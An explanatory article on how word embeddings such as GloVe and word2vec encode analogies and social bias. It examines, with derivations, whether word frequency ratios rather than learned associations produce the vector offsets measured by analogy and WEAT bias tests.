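# Do word frequency ratios drive the analogies and bias measured in word embeddings?

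## What are word embeddings, and how are analogies and bias measured in them?

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a vector, a list of a few hundred numbers. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, without a dictionary or human labels, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The idea goes back to the linguist Zellig Harris, whose distributional hypothesis holds that such words have similar meanings. Embeddings became a standard tool after 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released the program word2vec. A Stanford group followed in 2014 with GloVe. Both programs give a word the same vector in every sentence, whereas later language models compute a new vector for each context.

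Word embeddings became famous for vector arithmetic. If you subtract the vector for *man* from the vector for *king* and add the one for *woman*, the nearest word, excluding those three, is *queen*. The same arithmetic also produced social stereotypes, and researchers began using embeddings to measure prejudice in text. Interpreting those measurements requires knowing what determines the vectors.

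### Counting words and their neighbours

Word embeddings are based on two kinds of count. The unigram frequency of a word, written *f*, is the number of times it occurs in a corpus. The co-occurrence count of two words, written *F*, is the number of times they occur within a fixed distance of each other, called the window. With a window of two words on each side, *nurse* in "the tired nurse left the hospital" co-occurs with *the* (twice), *tired* and *left*, but not with *hospital*, which is three words away.

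Raw co-occurrence counts mostly reflect how common the words are. Nearly every English word has *the* in its neighbourhood, and this tells us very little about any of them. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, corrects for this by comparing the observed count with the count that the two words' separate frequencies predict. In a corpus of *M* words with a window of *m* words on each side, every occurrence of a word *t* has 2*m* neighbours. If words fell at random, a share $f_s/M$ of those neighbours would be the word *s*. So

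$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,s)=\log\frac{F_{t,s}}{2m\,f_t f_s/M}.$$

Suppose a corpus has a million words, and we count the five words on each side of a word as its neighbours. *Nurse* occurs 200 times, *hospital* 500 times and *the* 60,000 times. If the words were in random order, *nurse* would co-occur with *hospital* about 10 × 200 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 1 time, and with *the* about 120 times. Suppose the real counts are 20 and 120. *The* is the more frequent neighbour, but its PMI with *nurse* is log 1 = 0, while that of *hospital* is log 20, about 3.0 in natural logarithms. A pair that co-occurs less often than expected by chance has a negative PMI. A pair that never co-occurs has a PMI of minus infinity, which is a practical problem because most pairs of words never do.

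### What GloVe and SGNS fit

Both methods learn two vectors for each word. The word vector *u* is used when the word is at the centre of a window, and the context vector *v* is used when the word is a neighbour of the centre word. Training adjusts these vectors until the dot product $u_t\cdot v_s$ (the sum of their entry-by-entry products) is close to a number computed from the counts.

In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) note that the literature doesn't explain why each word has two vectors, and they offer a reason. The word *dog* rarely occurs near another *dog*, so the model should give that pair a low dot product. If *dog* had only one vector, the dot product would be that vector's squared length, which cannot be negative. Using two vectors removes this limit because the dot product of two different vectors can be negative.

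GloVe grew out of an observation about ratios. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, compared the neighbours of *ice* and *steam* in a corpus of six billion words. *Solid* was 8.9 times as probable near *ice* as near *steam*, and *gas* only 0.085 times as probable. *Water*, which goes with both, came out at 1.36, and *fashion*, which goes with neither, at 0.96. They wanted differences between word vectors to encode the logarithms of such ratios, and that requirement led them to

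$$u_t\cdot v_s + a_t + b_s = \log F_{t,s}.$$

Each word has two additive constants, *a* and *b*, one for each of its two roles. In the derivation, $a_t$ absorbs the logarithm of the word's total count, and $b_s$ restores the symmetry between the roles. The vectors can also carry some of the frequency, because the equation fixes only the sum of its terms. This is an inference from the formula that Pennington and colleagues do not make themselves. GloVe fits the equation by weighted least squares on pairs that occur, and gives less weight to pairs with counts under 100.

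Skip-gram with negative sampling, or SGNS, is the usual training method of word2vec, and on the face of it there is no table of counts anywhere in it. The program runs through the text and, for each real pair of word and neighbour, draws *k* random words as false neighbours. It then adjusts the vectors so that the dot product tells real pairs from false ones. In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where this procedure ends up. Write *x* for the dot product of one pair, *E* for its expected count under chance, and σ(*x*) for 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the probability that the model assigns to the pair being real. That pair then contributes

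$$F\log\sigma(x)+kE\log\sigma(-x)$$

to the quantity that training maximises. Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^x = F/(kE)$, and therefore

$$u_t\cdot v_s=\mathrm{PMI}(t,s)-\log k.$$

So SGNS fits PMI shifted by a constant. In the invented corpus, with *k* = 5, the target is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 for *nurse* and *hospital*, and −1.6 for *nurse* and *the*. GloVe's targets for the same pairs, before accounting for its additive terms, are log 20 = 3.0 and log 120 = 4.8, so *nurse* and *the* have the higher target.

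This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the vectors have enough dimensions to fit every target independently. Real vectors do not have enough. In Levy and Goldberg's tests with *k* = 5, SGNS finished 39% away from the optimum of its objective with 100 dimensions and 7% away with 1,000. When the vectors cannot fit every target, training prioritises frequent pairs. The second assumption is that the program draws false neighbours in proportion to their frequency. Word2vec actually draws them in proportion to frequency raised to the power 0.75, the smoothing exponent α, so rare words are drawn more often than their frequency would predict. As a result, the neighbour's frequency cancels only in part.

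After training, word2vec users normally keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors. Pennington and colleagues instead add each word's two vectors together, for a small gain in accuracy. Either way, the analogy and bias measures compare the resulting vectors with one another, while the equations above constrain products of a word vector with a *context* vector.

### Solving an analogy

These comparisons use cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors.

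To answer "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to what?", the offset method computes *king* − *man* + *woman* and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The difference *king* − *man* is the offset, and the method assumes that adding it to *woman* leads to *queen*. One rule is easy to overlook: the program leaves the three input words out of the search. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, rewrote the method in a form that makes the reason visible. For vectors of length one, the winner is the word *x* that maximises

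$$\cos(x,\textit{king})-\cos(x,\textit{man})+\cos(x,\textit{woman}).$$

When *x* is *king* itself, the first term is 1, and the other two nearly cancel if *king* is about as close to *man* as to *woman*. The total is then close to 1, which the score for *queen* is unlikely to exceed. The exclusion rule therefore contributes to every success, which is one reason for caution about using the method to test what the vectors encode.

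The formula also explains some failures. Levy and Goldberg used vectors trained on Wikipedia to find the word that is to *Baghdad* as *England* is to *London*. The Result was *Mosul*, which scored 0.748 in total against 0.655 for *Iraq* because its closeness to *Baghdad* outweighed the other two terms.

The usual benchmark, from Google, has 19,544 questions in 14 types, half about meaning (capitals and countries, family terms) and half about grammar (*dance* and *dancing*). Only exact matches count as correct. Accuracy was 62.7% with Levy and Goldberg's SGNS vectors and 75% with GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. When Levy and Goldberg dropped the closeness requirement and required only that the two offsets point in the same direction, accuracy fell to 14.5%. They explain that, given *king*, a search on direction alone will find feminine words but not necessarily royal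 ones.

They also tried the questions on untrained vectors, which are long lists of PMI values with the negative ones set to zero. With an improved scoring formula that multiplies the cosines instead of adding them, accuracy on the Google questions was 68.2% for these vectors and 66.7% for the trained ones. The regularities are already in the counts and training preserves them, so we can limit the search for an explanation to what the counts contain.

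Researchers still use offsets. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) measures how close to parallel the two offsets are in analogies completed by people and by language models. It also includes the frequency of the chosen word as a separate predictor of how highly people rate the answer.

### Scoring social bias

A bias test needs a scored word, such as *nurse*, and two sets of group words that stand for the groups being compared, such as *she* and *woman* for women and *he* and *man* for men. The simple bias score is the scored word's mean cosine with one set minus its mean cosine with the other. If *nurse* has a cosine of 0.40 with *she* and 0.30 with *he*, the score is 0.10 towards *she*. Researchers read this difference as bias. Some closeness to both *she* and *he* is harmless, since all three words concern people.

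Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) drew wide attention to the subject with *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*. They took a public word2vec embedding of Google News text, scaled every vector to length one, and projected occupation words onto the direction from *he* to *she*. (For vectors of length one, this is the simple bias score with one word per group, up to a constant factor.) *Homemaker*, *nurse* and *receptionist* lay furthest towards *she*, and *maestro*, *skipper* and *protege* furthest towards *he*. Ten crowd workers judged each occupation for stereotype, and the projections correlated with their judgments at 0.51. The projections also correlated at 0.81 with those from a GloVe embedding of web text, so they are not peculiar to one program or corpus. This agreement does not show that they come from stereotypes, because news and web pages are both in English,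 with broadly similar word frequencies, and an effect of frequency could appear in both.

The analogy in the title came from the same embedding, which returns *homemaker* when given *man*, *computer programmer* and *woman*. To study analogies more systematically, the team departed from the standard offset method and fixed only the pair *she* and *he*. They then searched for pairs of words that lay fairly close together and had an offset nearly parallel to that one. Ten crowd workers judged 150 pairs found this way. At least half of the workers called a pair gender-appropriate in 72 cases (such as *queen* and *king*, *convent* and *monastery*) and stereotyped in 29 (such as *sewing* and *carpentry*, *nurse* and *surgeon*).

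Counting how often two words appear together, known as first-order association, would miss some gender bias. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that the phrase *male nurse* is several times more frequent than *female nurse*, presumably because writers seldom mention what they take for granted, so *nurse* would look male by this measure. Embeddings can also pick up second-order association, where two words appear with the same third words, and by that measure *nurse* is closer to the female terms.

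The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, turns the simple bias score into a statistical test. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another. WEAT takes two sets of scored words, *X* and *Y*, and two comparison sets, *A* and *B*. It computes the simple score *s* of every word in *X* and *Y* against *A* and *B*, and then the effect size

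$$d=\frac{\text{mean of } s \text{ over } X-\text{mean of } s \text{ over } Y}{\text{standard deviation of } s \text{ over } X \text{ and } Y \text{ together}}.$$

To compute a p-value, the test reshuffles the words of *X* and *Y* into new halves and counts how often a random split gives a larger difference than the real one. Suppose two science words score 0.10 and 0.06 towards the male terms, and two arts words score 0.00 and −0.04. The means differ by 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.054, so *d* is 1.86, out of a maximum of 2. Dividing all four scores by ten would leave *d* at 1.86, so the effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate but not how far apart they are.

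Caliskan and colleagues used word lists from the original psychological studies to run the test on GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text. They found every association they looked for.

| Words compared | Measured against | Effect size, people | Effect size, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
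| European American, African American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male, female terms | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, arts | Male, female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

Some rows compare words for social groups, and others measure other words against the social groups, but the calculation is the same. Caliskan and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns of numbers directly, because the "subjects" are words in a WEAT and people in the psychological test.

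In the names test, the team dropped some African American names because they were too rare in the corpus, and dropped as many European American names at random to keep the lists equally long. This did not balance how often the names occur.

In their most striking result, a normalised version of the simple score correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of workers who were women in 2015, across 50 occupations. Word frequencies alone could produce this only if the frequencies of the occupation names correlated with women's share of the jobs.

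### Two explanations for the same readings

The counts behind all these results show how often each word occurs and which words occur together more or less often than expected from those frequencies. In principle, either kind of information could make two offsets match or move a bias score away from zero.

Williams and Heidenreich (2022) pursue the first possibility in *To Know by the Company Words Keep*, asking whether matching frequency ratios, $f_{king}/f_{man}\approx f_{queen}/f_{woman}$, explain the analogy "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*". If *king* occurred a tenth as often as *man*, and *queen* a tenth as often as *woman*, the two offsets might agree because of frequency alone, regardless of royalty or gender.

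The rival account rests on learned associations. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) proves, for SGNS vectors that fit their targets exactly, a conjecture which it credits to Pennington and colleagues: the analogy holds when every word *w* in the vocabulary satisfies

$$\frac{p(w\mid \textit{king})}{p(w\mid \textit{queen})}\approx\frac{p(w\mid \textit{man})}{p(w\mid \textit{woman})}.$$

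Here *p*(*w* | *king*) is the probability of finding *w* near *king*. If *beard* is five times as probable near *man* as near *woman*, it must be about five times as probable near *king* as near *queen*, and the two ratios must also roughly match for every other word. This condition concerns which words occur near these four words and does not include the four words' own frequencies.

The same doubt applies to bias scores. *Nurse* may lie nearer to *she* than to *he* because people write about nurses and women in similar terms. But *he* and *she* also differ in how often they occur, and *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) proves that under idealised conditions such a difference is enough for a neutral word to score as biased on WEAT. How much of a given analogy or bias score comes from frequency ratios, and how much from learned associations?

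## How could word frequencies alone produce consistent vector differences?

Williams and Heidenreich start by imagining a text in which each word occurs as often as in the real corpus but has random neighbours, so the text contains no associations between words. If vectors trained on this text still differ from one another in consistent ways, the word frequencies must cause those differences.

### A text with frequencies and nothing else

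Their independent frequencies model sets every co-occurrence count in this text to the number expected by chance, which is the expression under the line in the formula for PMI:

$$F_{t,w}=\frac{2m\,f_t f_w}{M}.$$

In the invented corpus of a million words, *nurse* and *hospital* now co-occur once instead of 20 times, while *nurse* and *the* still co-occur 120 times. Every pair has a PMI of 0 and a count above zero, although many counts are tiny. For example, two words that occur once each have an expected count of 0.00001. Anyone can compute the whole table from a list of word frequencies alone.

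A method that fits PMI has almost nothing to learn from such a table, because every pair has the same target. *EigenNoise* (Heidenreich and Williams, 2022), a companion paper by the same two authors, gives this as the reason for removing the additive terms from GloVe. The simplified GloVe fits the logarithms of the counts themselves, which vary between pairs. The derivation is easiest to follow in this version.

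### GloVe without additive terms

The simplified method makes the product $u_t\cdot v_w$ equal to $\log F_{t,w}$. If the counts come from the independent frequencies model, that means

$$u_t\cdot v_w=\log f_t+\log f_w+\log\frac{2m}{M}.$$

Now write the same equation for another word *s* in place of *t*, and subtract. The last two terms are the same in both equations, so they cancel:

$$(u_t-u_s)\cdot v_w=\log\frac{f_t}{f_s}.$$

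The right-hand side does not contain *w*, so the difference between the two word vectors has the same product with the context vector of every word in the vocabulary, namely the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Williams and Heidenreich call this the frequency-ratios property.

They write the ratio inverted, as $\log(f_s/f_t)$, both here and in their formal definition. Inverting a ratio changes only the sign of its logarithm, so the magnitudes and the conclusion about pairs with equal ratios stay the same. The sign does matter when comparing methods.

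In a Wikipedia corpus, *he* occurs 11,815,189 times and *she* 3,517,570 times. The ratio is 3.36, and its natural logarithm is 1.21. If the text had no associations between words, *he* would appear 3.36 times as often as *she* beside any word, because *he* is more frequent overall. In the simplified GloVe, the dot product of *he* − *she* with the context vector of any word would then be 1.21, whether that word is *nurse*, *hospital* or *carburettor*.

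From this, Williams and Heidenreich conclude that two pairs of words with the same frequency ratio have differences that operate in the same way. It is possible to go a step further than they do and write down vectors that fit the model exactly. Two numbers per word are enough:

$$u_t=(\log f_t,\;1),\qquad v_w=\left(1,\;\log f_w+\log\tfrac{2m}{M}\right).$$

Multiplying these out gives the target for every pair. All the word vectors lie on one straight line, in order of frequency, and every offset points along that line. *King* − *man* equals *queen* − *woman* exactly when *king* is to *man* in frequency as *queen* is to *woman*. Frequencies alone can therefore produce perfect parallelograms, which is what the argument needed to show. (Longer vectors may also have components at right angles to every context vector. Those components have no effect on the fit, and the parallelograms need not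 hold for them.)

Under the same construction, the frequency account of analogies cannot distinguish between equally frequent words. Suppose *man* occurs 1,000 times, *king* 100 times and *woman* 800 times. Then *king* − *man* + *woman* gives the vector shared by all words that occur 80 times. If *queen* occurs 80 times, it has that vector, but so does *gravel* if it also occurs 80 times. Matching ratios, which Williams and Heidenreich later turn into their dissonance score, could make an analogy's offsets agree, but something else in the counts has to distinguish *queen* from the other words.

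The frequency-ratios property constrains the offsets between word vectors, but it doesn't determine the cosine scores that analogy solvers and bias tests compute from the vectors. If we multiply the first coordinate of every word vector by ten and divide the first coordinate of every context vector by ten, the dot product of every word vector with every context vector stays the same. The fit is therefore just as good, and equal offsets remain equal, but the angles between word vectors change, and so do their cosines.

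Heidenreich and Williams also tested vectors made from frequency alone. They assumed that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank (a rough regularity known as Zipf's law), computed the co-occurrence table from the ranks and factorised it. They then compared these vectors with GloVe vectors trained on news text and vectors of random numbers in labelling words with their parts of speech. With the vectors held fixed, accuracy was 64–74% for the frequency vectors, depending on the window size, 85–89% for GloVe and 60–77% for the random numbers. When training could adjust the vectors, the frequency vectors reached 86.5–89.6%, close behind GloVe and ahead of the random ones. The frequency vectors were therefore good starting values, but without adjustment they were about as useful for labelling as random numbers, even though their differences were consistent.

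### GloVe with additive terms

The published version of GloVe includes the additive terms, and they change the result. In *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms*, Newell, Kenyon-Dean and Cheung (2019) trained GloVe with its default settings and found that each term ended up very close to the logarithm of its word's total co-occurrence count, minus a constant. The terms for two words add up to the logarithm of the co-occurrence count expected by chance. Subtracting that sum from the target leaves the vectors to fit PMI. In the independent frequencies model, PMI is 0 for every pair, so the difference between two word vectors would have a dot product of 0 with every context vector.

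Williams and Heidenreich get round this by looking more closely at a published plot of the additive terms, from a 2020 paper by the same group. They see a trend slightly steeper than proportional and describe it with an exponent γ greater than 1, so that $a_t=\gamma\log f_t$ plus a constant, and likewise for $b_w$. The vectors then have to make up the difference:

$$(u_t-u_s)\cdot v_w=(1-\gamma)\log\frac{f_t}{f_s}.$$

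The formula Williams and Heidenreich print here, $(\gamma-1)\log(f_s/f_t)$, is correct. But because they inverted the ratio in the earlier formula, the two results appear to have the same sign when their signs are opposite. With γ above 1, the additive terms overshoot, and frequent words get lower products to compensate. They do not estimate γ. If γ were 1.1, *he* − *she* would have a product of −0.12 with every context vector, compared with +1.21 without the additive terms.

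The evidence that γ differs from 1 is thin. Newell and colleagues regard the additive terms as close enough to log frequency that the vectors simply encode PMI. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) reports the same close match and cites an earlier measurement by Shi and Liu, in which the correlation between the additive terms and log frequency rose to about 0.8 during training. A correlation of 0.8 leaves room for scatter, but it doesn't determine the slope, which is what γ measures. Williams and Heidenreich note that the steeper trend appears only among the most frequent words.

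A more basic objection follows from GloVe's own equation. If the counts come from the independent frequencies model, the equation holds exactly, with zero loss, for *any* value of γ. The vectors can carry all of the frequency, none of it, or a negative amount, and the additive terms make up the difference. So the data do not determine the size of the effect, or even its sign. Those depend on the starting values and the path that training takes. A γ read off a plot for real text does not carry over to a text without associations, and Williams and Heidenreich overstate the case when they write that GloVe's behaviour ensures the property.

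GloVe also has an exponent of 0.75, which is easily confused with the smoothing exponent of SGNS. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) explains that GloVe weights a pair with a count *F* below 100 by $(F/100)^{0.75}$. This weight determines how much the pair matters in the fit but does not change the value being fitted, so it does not enter the derivation.

### Softmax word2vec

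Negative sampling is a cheap substitute for an earlier word2vec objective, which uses the softmax function. Goldberg and Levy set out this version as a model of the probability that a neighbour of *t* is the word *w*:

$$p(w\mid t)=\frac{e^{u_t\cdot v_w}}{\sum_l e^{u_t\cdot v_l}}.$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which makes the method slow. Training maximises the sum of $F_{t,w}\log p(w\mid t)$ over all pairs.

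To find the optimum, consider one word *t* and ask what happens when its product with *w* increases a little. The numerator contributes $F_{t,w}$ to the derivative, once for each time *w* really is a neighbour. The denominator appears once for every neighbour of *t*, whichever word that is, and contributes $-p(w\mid t)\sum_l F_{t,l}$. The two balance when

$$p(w\mid t)=\frac{F_{t,w}}{\sum_l F_{t,l}}.$$

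At the optimum, then, the predicted probability of *w* is the share of *t*'s neighbours in the corpus that are *w*. Taking logarithms gives the products:

$$u_t\cdot v_w=\log\frac{F_{t,w}}{\sum_l F_{t,l}}+g_t.$$

The constant $g_t$ is arbitrary because adding the same number to all of *t*'s products multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so every probability is unchanged.

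Williams and Heidenreich state this result without the constant, saying that softmax word2vec factorises the table of log conditional probabilities. Much of their proof was already in print, although they describe it as the first to the best of their knowledge. *An Analysis on the Learning Rules of the Skip-Gram Model* (2020) had shown that the predicted probabilities match those of the corpus, and taking logarithms of that result gives the theorem. Landgraf and Bellay (2017), in *word2vec Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling is a Weighted Logistic PCA*, mention an even earlier result that treats the softmax objective as a form of principal component analysis for counts. Williams and Heidenreich add an explicit treatment of pairs that never co-occur, and they apply the result to a text without associations. A later derivation, in *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026), keeps the free constant,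 which matters.

In a text without associations, the neighbours of *nurse* are a fair sample of the whole corpus, and so are the neighbours of every other word. The share that are *w* is $f_w/M$, so

$$u_t\cdot v_w=\log f_w-\log M+g_t.$$

The frequency of *t* has disappeared and the frequency of *w* remains. For this reason the property holds for differences between *context* vectors:

$$u_w\cdot(v_t-v_s)=\log\frac{f_t}{f_s}.$$

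Williams and Heidenreich state this ratio in the correct direction in their appendix. The value for *he* and *she* is again 1.21, which means that the model predicts *he* 3.36 times as often as *she* beside any given word.

The difference between two *word* vectors, by contrast, has the same product, $g_t-g_s$, with every context vector, but this product need not be related to word frequency. In Williams and Heidenreich's proof, $g_t=\log\beta_t$, and the property holds for both word and context vectors if $\beta_t$ equals the word's share of the corpus. But the proof also requires $\beta_t$ to be close to 1, and no word's share is nearly that large. In the invented corpus, it would be 0.06 for *the* and 0.0002 for *nurse*. The softmax objective has the same value for every choice of constants, so optimizing it does not favor this choice.

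### Skip-gram with negative sampling

For SGNS, the starting point is Levy and Goldberg's result that the exponential of the product equals the real count of a pair divided by its count among the false neighbours. They note that allowing for the smoothing exponent is a simple change. The program draws *k* false neighbours for each real one, or $2mkf_t$ for the word *t*. The share of these that are *w* is $f_w^{\alpha}/Z$, where *Z* is the sum of $f^{\alpha}$ over the vocabulary. Hence

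$$e^{u_t\cdot v_w}=\frac{F_{t,w}\,Z}{2mk\,f_t\,f_w^{\alpha}}.$$

Substitute the independent frequencies model for $F_{t,w}$. The factor $2mf_t$ cancels, and the logarithm is

$$u_t\cdot v_w=(1-\alpha)\log f_w+\log\frac{Z}{kM}.$$

Again only the neighbour's frequency survives, but this time the smoothing exponent shrinks its effect. The difference between two context vectors gives

$$u_w\cdot(v_t-v_s)=(1-\alpha)\log\frac{f_t}{f_s}.$$

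At the usual α of 0.75, the value for *he* and *she* is a quarter of 1.21, or 0.30. This means SGNS predicts that the odds of a pair being real are 1.35 times as high for *he* as for *she*, whatever the other word is. Smoothing causes this difference by making frequent words rarer among the false neighbours than among the real ones, which slightly raises the predicted odds that a frequent word is a real neighbour wherever it occurs.

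Williams and Heidenreich also print this ratio inverted. The error starts in the first line of their proof, which puts a minus sign before the PMI term where Levy and Goldberg's result has a plus. With the sign corrected, the frequent word has the higher product, as in softmax word2vec.

An experimenter can remove this particular property by setting α to 1, which makes the factor 1 − α zero. Levy and Goldberg ran their own comparisons at that setting, but they report that an exponent of 0.75 does somewhat better on some tests of meaning.

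Williams and Heidenreich do not apply the same algebra to real text, but it works there as well. The real count equals the expected count multiplied by the exponential of PMI, so at the optimum

$$u_w\cdot(v_{he}-v_{she})=\mathrm{PMI}(w,\textit{he})-\mathrm{PMI}(w,\textit{she})+0.30.$$

The frequency ratio adds the same amount to every word, so using this product as a bias score would shift all words towards *he* without changing their ranking. A word with no preference would score 0.30, and a word would have to lean towards *she* by a factor of 1.35 to score zero. Subtracting a constant would correct this kind of score for the effect of frequency.

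### The ratio is in the vectors that users discard

The table shows the product of *he* − *she* with any context vector, for a text without associations. Audits normally compare word vectors with each other instead, and the derivations give a very different result for those comparisons.

| Method | Difference of word vectors | Difference of context vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe without additive terms | 1.21 | 1.21 |
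| GloVe with additive terms | (1 − γ) × 1.21, with γ undetermined | (1 − γ) × 1.21, with γ undetermined |
| Softmax word2vec | A constant that need not reflect frequency | 1.21 |
| SGNS, α = 0.75 | 0 | 0.30 |
| SGNS, α = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero for SGNS comes from Williams and Heidenreich's appendix. One sentence there attributes the property to word vectors, but the equations before and after it clearly show otherwise. The frequency of *t* cancels because the program draws *k* false neighbours for *t* for every real one. If *he* is 3.36 times as frequent as *she*, it gets 3.36 times as many real and false neighbours, so the odds stay the same.

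If the context vectors span the whole space and the difference between two word vectors has a zero dot product with all of them, that difference must be zero. SGNS would then give *he*, *she*, *nurse* and *carburettor* the same word vector. With hundreds of dimensions and almost nothing to fit, some components of the random starting values could remain, but these would be unrelated to frequency ratios. This inference from the zero in the appendix is a serious problem for the frequency account, because exact training with the most widely used word2vec method on a text without associations would produce no frequency-based offsets between word vectors.

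Real text leads to the same place. For SGNS word vectors at the optimum, the terms for the neighbour's frequency and for smoothing cancel, and

$$(u_t-u_s)\cdot v_w=\log\frac{p(w\mid t)}{p(w\mid s)}.$$

*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, the rival account, uses these ratios, which compare how probable each word is near *king* and near *queen*. The frequencies of *t* and *s* do not appear in the formula, whatever the value of α. If frequency ratios do influence the SGNS word vectors that people use, the influence must come from something outside the formula, such as training that stops short of the optimum or the use of cosines.

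Only one of the two tables of vectors is sure to have the property, and word2vec users drop that one and keep the word vectors. The study of the origins of bias mentioned above also keeps only the word vectors of its GloVe embeddings. This is the opposite of what Williams and Heidenreich assume when they suggest that the asymmetry could explain why users traditionally keep only one table.

Combining each word's two vectors, as Pennington and colleagues do for GloVe, would make the difference between *he* and *she* depend on their frequency ratio again. In a text without associations, the SGNS word vectors contribute nothing to this difference, but the context vectors contribute 0.30. An auditor who has only the finished vectors therefore needs to know how their maker combined the two tables.

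Which vectors encode word frequency also depends on which word the method predicts. Skip-gram predicts the neighbour from the centre word, and the neighbour's vector encodes the frequency. Levy and Goldberg analysed a related training method, noise-contrastive estimation, and found that it fits the log probability of the word given its *context*, minus a constant. If the independent frequencies model replaces the real counts, that target becomes the log frequency of the word, and the full ratio of 1.21 appears in the word vectors instead.

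### What "exact at the optimum" assumes

All of these results describe vectors that fit their targets perfectly. Under the independent frequencies model, two dimensions are enough for a perfect fit in GloVe and one is enough in SGNS. Real text takes far more, and SGNS fell short of its optimum in all of Levy and Goldberg's tests. Their figures measure the objective as a whole, so they don't show whether the error differs between frequent and rare words. If it does, it could bring frequency into the word vectors in a way the derivation does not cover. Williams and Heidenreich leave the analysis of gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that produces the vectors, to future work.

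Pairs that never co-occur cause a different problem. The independent frequencies model has no such pairs, because it gives every pair an expected count above zero, which has a logarithm. Counts in actual text are whole numbers, so they can be zero. In the invented corpus, *nurse* and a word that occurs 50 times have an expected count of 0.1. If the corpus were randomly shuffled, the two words would never co-occur in about nine out of ten shuffles. Even shuffled text therefore departs from the model, and the methods handle zero counts in different ways.

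GloVe fits only word pairs that occur in the corpus, so a pair with an expected count of 0.1 is fitted only if it happens to occur at least once. Its target is then at least log 1 = 0, instead of the log 0.1 = −2.3 expected under the model. A pair that occurs once gets only about 3% of the full weight, but a rare word has few pairs with higher counts. GloVe should therefore understate how rare these words are, and frequency ratios involving them should come out too small.

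SGNS and softmax word2vec do account for pairs of words that never occur together. The target for these pairs' dot products is minus infinity, so training keeps lowering them and no finite vectors reach the optimum. For the softmax method, Williams and Heidenreich handle this with a limit. They give a share $\beta_t$ of the probability to the words that occur near *t* and divide the remaining $1-\beta_t$ equally among those that don't. As $\beta_t$ approaches 1, the dot products for pairs that occur approach the log conditional probabilities, while the others decrease without bound. "Exact" therefore means that the dot products for pairs that occur can get arbitrarily close to their targets.

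The gaps are a bigger problem for a difference between two vectors. If *w* occurs near *t* but never near *s*, the two products differ by an infinite amount at the optimum. If *w* occurs near neither, the difference is minus infinity less minus infinity, which is undefined. So the claim that a difference acts in the same way on *every* other word can hold only for words that occur near both *s* and *t*. This restriction is mild for *he* and *she*, which occur millions of times and appear near most common words, but for two rare first names it may exclude nearly all common words.

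## How closely does real text resemble the frequency-only model?

The frequency-ratios property is exact only for a text without associations. In real text it is at best approximate, and it becomes less accurate as words depend more strongly on their neighbours. Williams and Heidenreich therefore measured that dependence in two collections of English text.

### The information quality ratio

Their measure, the information quality ratio, is one average divided by another. Both averages run over all the co-occurrences in a corpus, so a frequent pair counts for more than a rare one. The top line is the average PMI, called the mutual information. The bottom line is the joint information, the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the pair's share of all co-occurrences:

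$$\mathrm{IQR}=\frac{\sum_{t,s}P_{t,s}\log\dfrac{P_{t,s}}{p_t\,p_s}}{-\sum_{t,s}P_{t,s}\log P_{t,s}}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of co-occurrences with *t* at the centre. The ratio is 0 if words are independent of their neighbours, as in the independent frequencies model, and 1 if each word completely determines its neighbour.

The invented corpus has ten million co-occurrences, ten for each of its million words. *Nurse* and *hospital* account for 20 of them, so the pair has a −log *P* of 13.1 and a PMI of 3.0. If all pairs had these two values, the ratio would be 3.0/13.1 = 0.23, even though the words in each pair would co-occur 20 times as often as chance predicts. *Nurse* and *the* add nothing to the numerator because their PMI is 0, but they add six times as many co-occurrences to the average as *nurse* and *hospital* do.

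Williams and Heidenreich found ratios below 0.5 in every sample they took from the Georgetown University Multilayer corpus (GUM), a collection of 150 documents with hand-annotated grammar. They infer that co-occurrences are "in some sense" more independent than dependent, though they call this view reductive.

The threshold of 0.5 is less informative than it looks. Let *H* be the uncertainty (entropy) about a neighbour before you know the centre word, and *c* the uncertainty that remains once you know it. With equal windows on both sides, the centre word and the neighbour have the same frequency distribution, and the definition reduces to

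$$\mathrm{IQR}=\frac{H-c}{H+c}.$$

This ratio reaches 0.5 only if *c* is a third of *H*, which means that knowing one word would have to remove two thirds of the uncertainty about a word picked at random from its window. No one would expect that of any language. If it removed a fifth, which would still be a strong association, the ratio would be 0.11. Williams and Heidenreich do not make this calculation, but it follows from their formula. We therefore can't tell from a ratio below 0.5 whether the independent frequencies model is a good approximation.

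### Wider windows and larger samples

The ratio falls as the window widens. A word's closest grammatical ties are usually to words a few places away, and a wide window adds many distant neighbours with little connection to it. Williams and Heidenreich model this by assuming that the number of grammatical dependencies falls as a power of their length. Their model counts neighbours only within a sentence, so the ratio levels off once the window is longer than most sentences. The exponent that best fits the ratios also matches the decline in GUM's annotated dependencies over a tenfold range of distances. Williams and Heidenreich take this as support for their conjecture that grammatical dependencies underlie the statistical ones, but say it needs testing on other annotated corpora.

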